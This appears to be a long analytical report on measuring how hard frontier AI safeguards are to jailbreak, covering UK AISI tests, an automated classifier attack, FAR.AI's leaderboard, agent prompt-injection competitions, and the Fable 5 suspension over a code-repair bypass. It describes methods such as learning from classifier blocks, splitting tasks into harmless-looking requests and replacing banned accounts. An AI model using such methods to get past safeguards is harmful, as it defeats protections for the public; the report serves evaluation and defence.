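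Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed further voluntary safety commitments at the White House on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). A new presidential task force then announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. It is unclear how binding this is. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's charter proposes only to examine whether the law should require such reports, including reports of attempts to bypass safeguards. The task force has 120 days, until early 2027, to send the president its findings, which will also cover standards for advanced models.

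## Measuring what a real attacker could do

The joint work of 2025 exposed flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, but it didn't show how easily a criminal with an ordinary account would have found them. A test can estimate that only if the testers have the same limits and freedom as a real attacker. Outside attackers have no design documents or classifier scores, and their money may run out. The developer monitors them while they work and may close their accounts at any moment. But attackers can take as long as they like, use any method and open many accounts.

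None of the main published tests reproduces all of these conditions, so each could overestimate or underestimate what a real attacker could do. Testers also measure effort in different units, such as hours of expert work, dollars, queries, or the share of attempts that succeed, and each unit leaves out something a real attacker would need.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures safeguards by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. The institute used requests about biological misuse to compare two unnamed models released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

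The two figures measure different kinds of work. The expert only had to find and apply an already public jailbreak for the earlier model, but had to invent a new one for the later model. The seven hours are therefore an estimate of the time needed to discover an attack. If someone published the new jailbreak, the next attacker might need only ten minutes to use it, at least until the developer fixed the flaw.

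The time a jailbreak takes also depends heavily on the subject and the company. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of the institute's red team, described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. People on social media can quickly get offensive answers from a model that its developer describes as well protected, perhaps because they are asking about subjects that the strongest safeguards don't cover.

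Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, because more capable models haven't proved much harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

The testers who logged these hours had help that a pure outsider would not. The institute tests safeguards in partnership with the companies, and OpenAI, for example, switched off account bans for it. The testers are also specialists with two years of practice, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric".

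Counting expert hours also leaves out the work that computers do. In The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reporter describes watching the red team use its own algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making a biological weapon. An expert with such a tool can try far more prompts in an hour than someone typing by hand.

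In 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, as The Decoder reported. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, even when the model was acting as an agent over several turns (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure applies to the version the team attacked, and customers may have had a stronger one since.

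### An automated attack with only outside access

Expert hours matter less if a program can search for attacks, as Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues showed in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026). Their program, developed at UK AISI, improves an attack by trial and error. The only feedback it uses is whether the classifier blocked each message, which any customer could also see. Earlier automated attacks on such strong defences needed more information, such as the classifier's scores or a jailbreak that a person had already found. Nearly every early attempt against a strong classifier fails, so a simple search gets no information about how to improve the attack. The new program avoids this problem by starting with easier targets and making them harder as the attack improves.

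The team tried the program on the Constitutional Classifiers that guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 660,000 queries at a cost of about $330. They tested the finished attack on biological questions that the program hadn't practised on, and graded the answers by how many specific technical details they contained. The average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% when the team added basic prompting. Against the input classifier of GPT-5, the program needed 800,000 queries, which cost $210, and the average score was 75.6%. In both cases the team also used a simple jailbreak that a person had found, because the program attacks only the classifier, not the model's own refusals.

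People had found Anthropic's classifiers much harder to break. In a public bounty on an earlier version, which offered up to $15,000, participants spent about 3,700 hours, held more than 300,000 chats, and found one fully universal jailbreak.

The $330 covers only the queries. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* adds that the method took months to develop. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. If that took four weeks at $5,000 a week, the labour would cost $20,000, about 60 times as much as the queries. But anyone who got a working copy would avoid most of that expense, so the institute withheld its code and some details of the method.

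The companies gave the program no inside information to guide its search, so in that respect the test resembled a real outside attack. But they exempted the team's accounts from bans, and Anthropic supplied the questions for testing the finished attack on its classifiers.

The exemption matters because the program sets off many flags as it searches. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone can stop this kind of attack, since the program can learn from any system that judges one message at a time. It recommends that developers also look for suspicious patterns across many messages. Anthropic and OpenAI have added countermeasures since learning of the attack.

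### What a ban costs an attacker

Flags protect a system only if they lead to something that hurts the attacker, such as a ban. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose developing an attack triggers 100 flags, and each has a 2% chance of getting the account banned. The chance that one account survives all 100 flags is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so an attacker who can get only one account will probably fail.

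Now suppose the attacker can open a new account after each ban and continue from the same point. On average, 100 flags lead to 100 × 0.02 = 2 bans. That many flags would probably stop someone with a single account, but this attacker would only have to replace about two accounts.

Bans would be more effective if each one made the attacker start over. The attacker would then lose between six and seven accounts on average before one survived all 100 flags. A ban alone doesn't erase the attacker's progress, because they still have any notes and programs on their own computer. But a developer can erase that progress by also studying the flagged messages and blocking the method.

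Bans would cost an attacker considerably more in an automated search. If one in 100 of the 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers were flagged, again with a 2% chance of a ban per flag, the attacker would get 6,600 flags and about 132 bans. At $5 per new account, replacing the banned ones would cost about $660, twice as much as the queries.

The price of a new account therefore matters, and it may be low. Adam Gleave, head of the research non-profit FAR.AI, considers bans weak at present because people can buy accounts from resellers. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that everyone he knows in China has an Anthropic account, even though Anthropic doesn't allow people there to create one. He suggests that developers require a minimum deposit, which would make accounts more expensive to replace without forcing customers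 to prove their identity. If each of the 132 banned accounts had required a $50 deposit, the attacker would have had to deposit $6,600.

Real bans are less regular than in these examples. A reviewer who has already seen 90 flags from an account is more likely to act on the next one. The reviewer may also notice that ten new accounts share a payment card or send nearly identical messages, and close them all at once. But if reviews take several days, a fast program could finish its search before anyone looks.

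When a developer switches off bans for a test, the results leave out the effects of bans, so the developer has to measure them separately. It could log when it would have closed a tester's account, and also ask testers to open replacement accounts to see whether its staff link them to the originals.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI tried to compare companies' safeguards by what it would cost an outsider to break them. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. They attacked the models through the paid interface that any software company can use, with no special access.

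They tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these categories. To save money, they tried each attack on a few requests first and dropped the attacks that did badly. The table shows the results for the four companies' latest models in July 2026.

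| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

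The expert made a large difference on the weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert's attacks mostly exploited the same weak points as the random ones, but more reliably. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological threats on either of the weaker models, although it found some in each of the other four subjects.

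The dollar figures depend on how the cost is defined. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is an average over all the jailbreaks that the random search found. A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, but has to check that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues put the cost of finding and checking one at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the subject and excluding biology. An attacker who skipped the cheap first round of checks could pay as much as $6,200 on Gemini. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than any of these prices because it stayed the same under every calculation the team tried.

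All of these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They cover the use of the model but not the labour of building the tools or the cost of replacing banned accounts, so a criminal starting from nothing would have to spend more.

The automatic grading probably made the models look somewhat safer than they were. When the team checked it against human judgements of 600 responses, it had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks but had counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes. At those error rates, an attack that worked on 90% of the requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold.

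Attackers can also choose among models. As *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out, someone who gives up on Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5. A developer needs to know the price of breaking its own model, but for a government worried about chemical weapons, the price of breaking the cheapest capable model matters more.

The same model can appear secure or insecure depending on what counts as a successful attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated attack on three Anthropic models using 7,826 different harmful requests. It counted each harmful answer that at least four of five AI judges confirmed, and found between 620 and 1,315 per model. It concluded that automated attacks could reliably break even the best models. FAR.AI tested two of the same models and found no universal jailbreak in either.

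Both findings can be right. A single harmful answer may be enough for someone missing one piece of information, but someone who needs help throughout a long project needs a jailbreak that keeps working. The testers may also have faced different safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter, after the US government banned it for about two weeks over a jailbreak (The Decoder), and FAR.AI tested it in mid-July.

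### Competitions to hijack agents

A public competition gives attackers more freedom than a small team, because hundreds of people can try their own ideas. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI describe a large competition to attack AI agents, which they held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. Across 44 scenarios, they tried to make agents based on 22 models break their rules, for example by revealing private medical records.

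Attackers made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. Despite this low rate, every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors, and the competition included some unreleased models. But the participants got little inside help and didn't know which model they were attacking. They did get immediate feedback on their attempts and had a strong incentive to keep trying. The agents' tools were simulated, so the results don't show whether the security of a real bank or hospital would have stopped the same attacks.

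A later competition also required that the agent's final reply give the user no sign of the attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even a 0.5% success rate can be dangerous if attackers can repeat their attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts at that rate, and a 59% chance in ten attempts at 8.5%. An attacker could also send the same malicious email to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail, and hijack about five of the agents at the lower rate. The attempts weren't independent, however, and the averages combine beginners with experts. A few skilled participants accounted for a large share of the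 successes, so a skilled attacker would probably do better than the average.

The participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could see the conversation between the user and the agent before they wrote their attack, and they knew exactly which action the attack had to make the agent take. A real attacker might have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to this kind of attack. The bound doesn't cover longer attacks, because participants couldn't continue an attack after seeing the agent's response.

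Gray Swan has since run new rounds of the competition, the latest in August 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan also set up a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents, the software that customers use. Its results should be more realistic than those from simulated tools. The report calls the bounty the most realistic challenge of its kind so far, though Reflection, which develops Beam, is one of the bounty's sponsors.

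### Errors in both directions

Help from the developer can make an attack look easier than it would be for an outsider. An attacker without classifier scores might need ten times as many attempts, and the extra attempts might raise enough flags to get the attacker's accounts closed before the attack worked.

Tests of what a model could do for an attacker can exaggerate the danger in a similar way. The simulated networks in which UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. A model that succeeds there might fail against a company whose staff monitor its network.

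A short or limited outside test can make a system look safer than it is. FAR.AI also ran its 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5, in the week of 29 June 2026, and found no universal jailbreak in any subject. UK AISI had earlier found one for cyber misuse in six hours. OpenAI's updates may explain part of the difference, since FAR.AI could have been attacking a stronger version. But the test also left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers and can succeed where fixed ones fail. Timm and colleagues excluded them because they cost too much to run across so many combinations.

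A real attacker has no reason to stop at fixed attacks. Gleave thinks a determined expert could break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks. This is compatible with the leaderboard's result, since the lower limit of $14,200 applies only to the kind of random search FAR.AI ran.

Developers can reduce the risk of missing a flaw by searching much harder than most outsiders could. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. If each hour cost one dollar, the search would have cost $700,000, about 50 times FAR.AI's lower limit. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had its own staff, outside companies, the US government and UK AISI attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total.

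Total hours of testing are hard to compare with what an attacker would need, because they don't show how varied the attempts were. Testers may spend a thousand hours on similar ideas and miss a flaw that someone with a new method would find quickly. Participants in Anthropic's bounty spent 3,700 hours to find one universal jailbreak. Once UK AISI had a different method, it found another against a later version of the same defence for $330 in queries.

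## What it proves when testers find nothing

Testers who reproduce an attack prove that the system has a flaw. If they find nothing, the system may have no flaw of the kind they looked for, or they may have missed it, and the result alone doesn't show which. Still, CSET points out that many people take a developer's promise to red-team a model for safety as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards.

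An announced attack also needs checking before it counts as proof. After Pliny the Liberator posted outputs from a supposedly jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of them hadn't come from Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported. Fable 5's safeguards pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so it would be easy to mistake an Opus 4.8 answer for a Fable 5 one. Someone who repeats the attack and records which model answers can rule out this mistake.

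### How far a clean result lowers the odds

How much a clean result proves depends on the test's detection rate, which is the chance that the testers would find a flaw if the system had one. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the exact relation.

Suppose a team tests 200 chatbots, half of which have a universal jailbreak. If its detection rate is 90%, it finds the jailbreak in 90 chatbots and misses it in 10. It also finds nothing in the 100 sound ones, so 110 chatbots pass the test. A chatbot that passes therefore has a 10 in 110 chance, or about 9%, of being flawed.

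A team with a detection rate of 40% would miss the jailbreak in 60 of the 100 flawed chatbots. These and the 100 chatbots without the flaw would pass, making 160 in total, so the chance that any one of them is flawed would be 60 in 160, or 37.5%. Both teams would report finding nothing in the chatbots they passed, but one that passed the second team's test is about four times as likely to be flawed as one that passed the first team's.

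If *p* is the probability of a flaw before the test and *d* is the detection rate, the probability of a flaw after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*). This assumes that testers never report a flaw that isn't there, which is reasonable if they reproduce every attack.

In the example, half of the chatbots had the flaw. For a real language model, the starting probability should probably be much higher. Anthropic thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. If the probability is 95% before the test, a clean result from the better team lowers it only to 66%, and a clean result from the weaker team lowers it only to 92%.

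Even a very good test therefore can't do much to show that no universal jailbreak exists. Testers can support a narrower claim, for example that a skilled team couldn't find a universal jailbreak within a week. That claim is more likely to be true to begin with, and a team that spent a month looking would probably find such an easy flaw if it existed.

Several weak tests can add up to a strong one. If five teams each have a 40% chance of finding a flaw that exists, and their chances are independent, all five will miss it with probability 0.6^5, or about 8%. If the flaw was as likely as not to exist before testing, five clean results would lower its probability to about 7%. But if all five teams try the same published jailbreaks, the last four add almost no evidence.

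### Estimating what the testers missed

Testers rarely know their detection rate, because they would need to know how many flaws exist. A developer can estimate the rate by planting some flaws. It could retrain a classifier to ignore one kind of disguised request, or give the team an old version of the safeguards that is still vulnerable to jailbreaks engineers have since fixed. If the team finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, its detection rate for flaws like those is about 75%. With only 20 to find, though, the true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 90%.

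In UK AISI's auditing game, testers looked for planted flaws, which were sandbagging models. If planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, the measured detection rate will be too high. If a developer uses old jailbreaks as the planted flaws, testers may also have read about them.

If two teams test the same system independently, the developer can estimate the number of flaws without planting any. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, including four that the first team also found. The second team has found a third of the first team's flaws. If its 10 flaws are also a third of all the flaws in the system, there are about 30 in total.

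The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30 flaws. Together the teams found 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain. The estimate is rough because it depends on the small number of flaws that both teams found. It would have been 40 if they had shared three flaws, and 24 if they had shared five.

The calculation only works if neither team knows what the other has found. If the second team has the first team's list, it may skip those flaws and look elsewhere. Suppose it still finds 10, but only one is on the first list. The estimate rises to 120, although the system hasn't changed. If the second team instead starts by checking the listed flaws, eight of its 10 may be on both lists, and the estimate falls to 15.

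The estimate is also too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 10 flaws that any competent team finds and 40 that each team has only a 10% chance of finding. Two teams would find about 14 flaws each, and might have only the 10 easy ones in common. The formula would give about 20 flaws instead of 50. Teams with the same training and favourite methods are especially likely to miss the same flaws.

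Sharing known vulnerabilities with testers, as Anthropic did with UK AISI and CAISI in 2025, gives them more time to find new ones but removes the overlap between separate findings that would help estimate how many remain. A developer could get some of both benefits by keeping two teams apart for the first week or two, then comparing their lists before letting them share everything.

When neither team finds anything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Anthropic's testers, for example, had found no universal jailbreaks when the company released Fable 5.

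### What testers found before the release of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work.

By then, testers had found no universal jailbreak in their thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes the tests of the cyber safeguards. Anthropic expected these safeguards to hold for several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but didn't expect them to be perfect.

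| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions about attacks within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks, but not reliably a whole one |
| Public bounty run by Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
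| Private bounty run by Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | One way to exploit a browser flaw, and jailbreaks for several simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of its tasks |

The automated attacker's result is the most informative, because Anthropic also ran the attacker against other models. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards, so it could beat weaker defences. Anthropic had also chosen tasks that less capable models could usually do, so a failure probably meant that the safeguards had worked. These results show that Fable 5's safeguards were a large improvement, but they don't measure the attacker's chance of finding a rare universal jailbreak.

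The bounties are weaker evidence than you would expect from their numbers. Participants in the public bounty weren't attacking Fable 5. No participant in either bounty could send automated requests through the API, or go back to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. UK AISI had broken Anthropic's earlier classifiers with an automated method that took 660,000 queries, so participants typing by hand had practically no chance of finding that kind of attack.

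Trajectory Labs tried that method for about five days and found no universal jailbreak. But reproducing the method had taken another researcher several weeks, so the contractor may have failed only because it ran out of time.

An earlier bounty on Anthropic's classifiers produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, which allows a very rough estimate of the public bounty's detection rate. If discoveries come at random at that rate, 1,000 hours of work has about a 24% chance of producing one. If we start with a 50% chance that the safeguards have a flaw as easy to find as the earlier one, finding nothing in that time lowers it only to 43%. The rate could easily be several times too high or too low, since it comes from one discovery on different safeguards, but the estimate suggests that 1,000 hours isn't enough to be confident that no such flaw exists.

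The private bounty tested the right model but was small. If 2,000 attempts all fail, a success rate of 0.15% is still plausible, because at that rate about one in 20 such bounties would find nothing. At the same rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

UK AISI's result was not clean. The institute cautioned that its findings were interim, its testing period was shortened, and it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. It therefore did not want readers to use its times to compare Fable 5 with other models. It was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model.

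### The suspension of Fable 5

On Thursday 11 June, two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials in the Trump administration about its own researchers' report on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed sources, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

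Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that nobody had objected.

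The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It imposed export controls that barred access by any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. Under US export rules, giving a noncitizen access to controlled technology counts as an export even inside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model.

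*‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 software with known vulnerabilities. The model refused to review the software for security problems, but it produced repairs when they asked it to fix the code. A model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, so an attacker could learn from the repairs where the software was weak. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability.

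On 26 June, the government relaxed the controls to let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had made "significant progress". The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, with the government's help, to block the method in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts the classifier's success rate at over 99%, while CyberScoop reported 99.9%. Both figures apply only to that method, not to others that might have the same effect. The new classifier also blocks more innocent requests during routine programming. Anthropic said CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but this is the company's account of CAISI's view.

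Anthropic also promised to cooperate more closely with government testers. Before it broadly releases models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give them early access to the models and their safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with them. It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for independent testing.

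### How the government and its critics saw the bypass

According to Anthropic, the order didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Outsiders know the government's reasoning mainly from unnamed sources who spoke to Axios. An administration official said other companies' models were not national security threats because they hadn't passed the bar Mythos set. The official said developers of any model at that level would have to go through the administration first, so that the national security agencies could strengthen their defences. Another source said Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

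This position makes more sense if the government was thinking about the harm a missed flaw could do. A 9% chance of a universal jailbreak might be acceptable in a model that gives attackers little help, but too high in one that can break into company networks by itself. However, the officials didn't publish an estimate of the risk or any evidence that Amazon's method gave access to those abilities.

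Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report. As Kahn recounts, she argued that defenders need a model to repair faulty code, explain the repair and write tests for it. She thought that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the bypass and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. Anthropic did block the method, but the extra false alarms support her view that a fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

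Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter in which about 100 security professionals called on the government to lift the controls. The signatories argued that several other models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi, could review code in much the same way. They also objected to taking a useful tool from defenders while Chinese models were improving quickly.

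Politics may have influenced the decision too. Kahn reports, citing Axios, that an official said the administration viewed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's choice of her may have inflamed the dispute. If so, the order is an even less reliable guide to how serious the bypass was.

### Why the tests and the Amazon report don't conflict

Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but its method was narrow, so Anthropic could truthfully say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's report would have contradicted a claim that the safeguards blocked every attack, but Anthropic had said at launch that such complete protection was probably impossible for any model.

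Tests before release had already found narrow jailbreaks, and Anthropic disclosed one of them, UK AISI's partial jailbreak, on launch day. It arguably went further than Amazon's, because it got answers about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and later some steps of an automated attack.

A narrow bypass could still be a sign of a universal jailbreak, but it is a weak sign if nearly every system has narrow bypasses. For example, if testers can find a narrow bypass in 95% of the systems that have a universal jailbreak and in 90% of those that don't, finding one raises the probability of a universal jailbreak only from 50% to about 51%.

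A jailbreak method would be much more worrying if it kept working as testers moved to different and more harmful tasks. Testers can check this directly, as UK AISI was doing when it tried to extend its jailbreak from single questions to whole attacks. If the method stops working, they still can't rule out a universal jailbreak of another kind.

### The dispute over severity

Anthropic distinguishes between minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak only gets the model to answer requests within the "safety margin", the set of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. In the bookshop, a customer might get the chatbot to say whether a crime novel is gruesome, which it normally refuses to discuss in case it gives away the plot. The customer would have got past a safeguard without learning the ending. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a particular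 dangerous behaviour.

Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 up to 30 June to be minor. To check Amazon's, it gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence that the results in the Amazon report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what other people could do with the method. A problem that every model can solve is too easy to show whether Fable 5 would have used its greater ability on a harder one. Anthropic wrote that the method hadn't exposed any abilities unique to Mythos-class models. Because this is also a report of finding nothing, its value depends on how hard anyone had tried to expose them.

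A better test would use vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Testers would try Amazon's method on Fable 5, with its original safeguards on, to see whether it found them. If it did, the bypass would be serious. If it refused or failed while Mythos 5 succeeded, Anthropic would have a much stronger case that the bypass was minor. Anthropic didn't report such a test.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

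The dispute was hard to settle partly because developers and governments had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft measure for cybersecurity, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What lowers the score | What raises the score |
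| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The method works on a single vulnerability | The method works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | The method works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the method takes months of specialist work | The method is public or very easy to find |

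The first two criteria describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A method that takes great skill with language models to use, but produces results that would impress an expert hacker, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if a narrow jailbreak reveals an unknown and critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to block the method.

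If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how easy it is to find or use. The method in the Amazon case took little skill, and anyone could learn about it after the news reports, so it would probably score high on ease and discoverability. But if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same, the capability gain is zero and the method is CJS-0. Someone who suspects that it would also work on harder vulnerabilities would give it some capability gain, and its simplicity would then count heavily toward a higher level.

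The same behaviour can also get different ratings on the scale at different times. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in logging software that a huge number of programs use, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool or model could, would have rated as severe because it would have given attackers a way into systems around the world. Graders could even have raised the rating to critical, since an unknown flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons for doing so. A jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell today rates zero, because every scanner already detects it.

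This makes sense as a measure of the help an attacker gets, since an attacker gains nothing from a model that repeats what free tools can already do. But a severity rating then needs a date and a list of the tools the graders used for comparison. A jailbreak can also become less severe without any work by the developer, because a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

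Severity is therefore a poor measure of how well safeguards work. If a classifier misses the same request in 2021 and 2026, it hasn't improved, even if the severity rating has fallen from critical to zero. To judge the safeguards, a developer also needs to know how much effort an attacker needs to get past them. Others could also dispute the ratings if the developer assigns them to its own models.

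### What Anthropic reported in September

Anthropic used the scale when it released an updated model, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or another recent model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. The claim is weaker than the one in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because a universal jailbreak that took months to find and that a trusted tester kept secret might not be critical.

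Anthropic had also changed what it wanted the safeguards to block. Fable 5.1 lets every customer look for vulnerabilities in source code, but it still blocks searching for them in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version. Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass in June to get Fable 5 to find flaws in code, but by September much of what they had obtained was available to customers without one.

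The new policy affected how Anthropic counted the results of outside tests. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1, sent more than 6,500 requests, and reported 11 possible jailbreaks across four tasks. It found no universal jailbreak and produced no complete working exploit with Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic reviewed the 11 cases and found that one consisted of finding and fixing a vulnerability, which the new policy allowed. In the other 10, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked harmless and that the policy also allowed.

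Six of those 10 attempts produced no working exploit. The other four succeeded only with the help of a second, less capable model, which supplied the decisive parts of the attack. Anthropic expects less capable models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. But a real attacker can combine models too, so Fable 5.1's contribution matters even if it can't complete the attack alone. Testers could measure that contribution by giving the less capable model the same tasks with and without Fable 5.1.

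## Who controls the scope, the grading and the publication of results

When Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged each case against its own policy on what the model should block and described the outcome in its own system card. Anthropic may have judged every case correctly, but outsiders can't check because they know the cases only from its description.

Testers' independence depends on who decides what to test, how serious a finding is, whether to publish it, and whether testers keep access after criticizing the company. Testers can control some of these decisions without controlling the others. An uninvited hacker like Pliny the Liberator can attack anything a customer can reach and publish the results the same day, but the company can close the hacker's account. An invited tester may see far more of the system but need the company's permission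 to describe it.

### How developers gain control over a test

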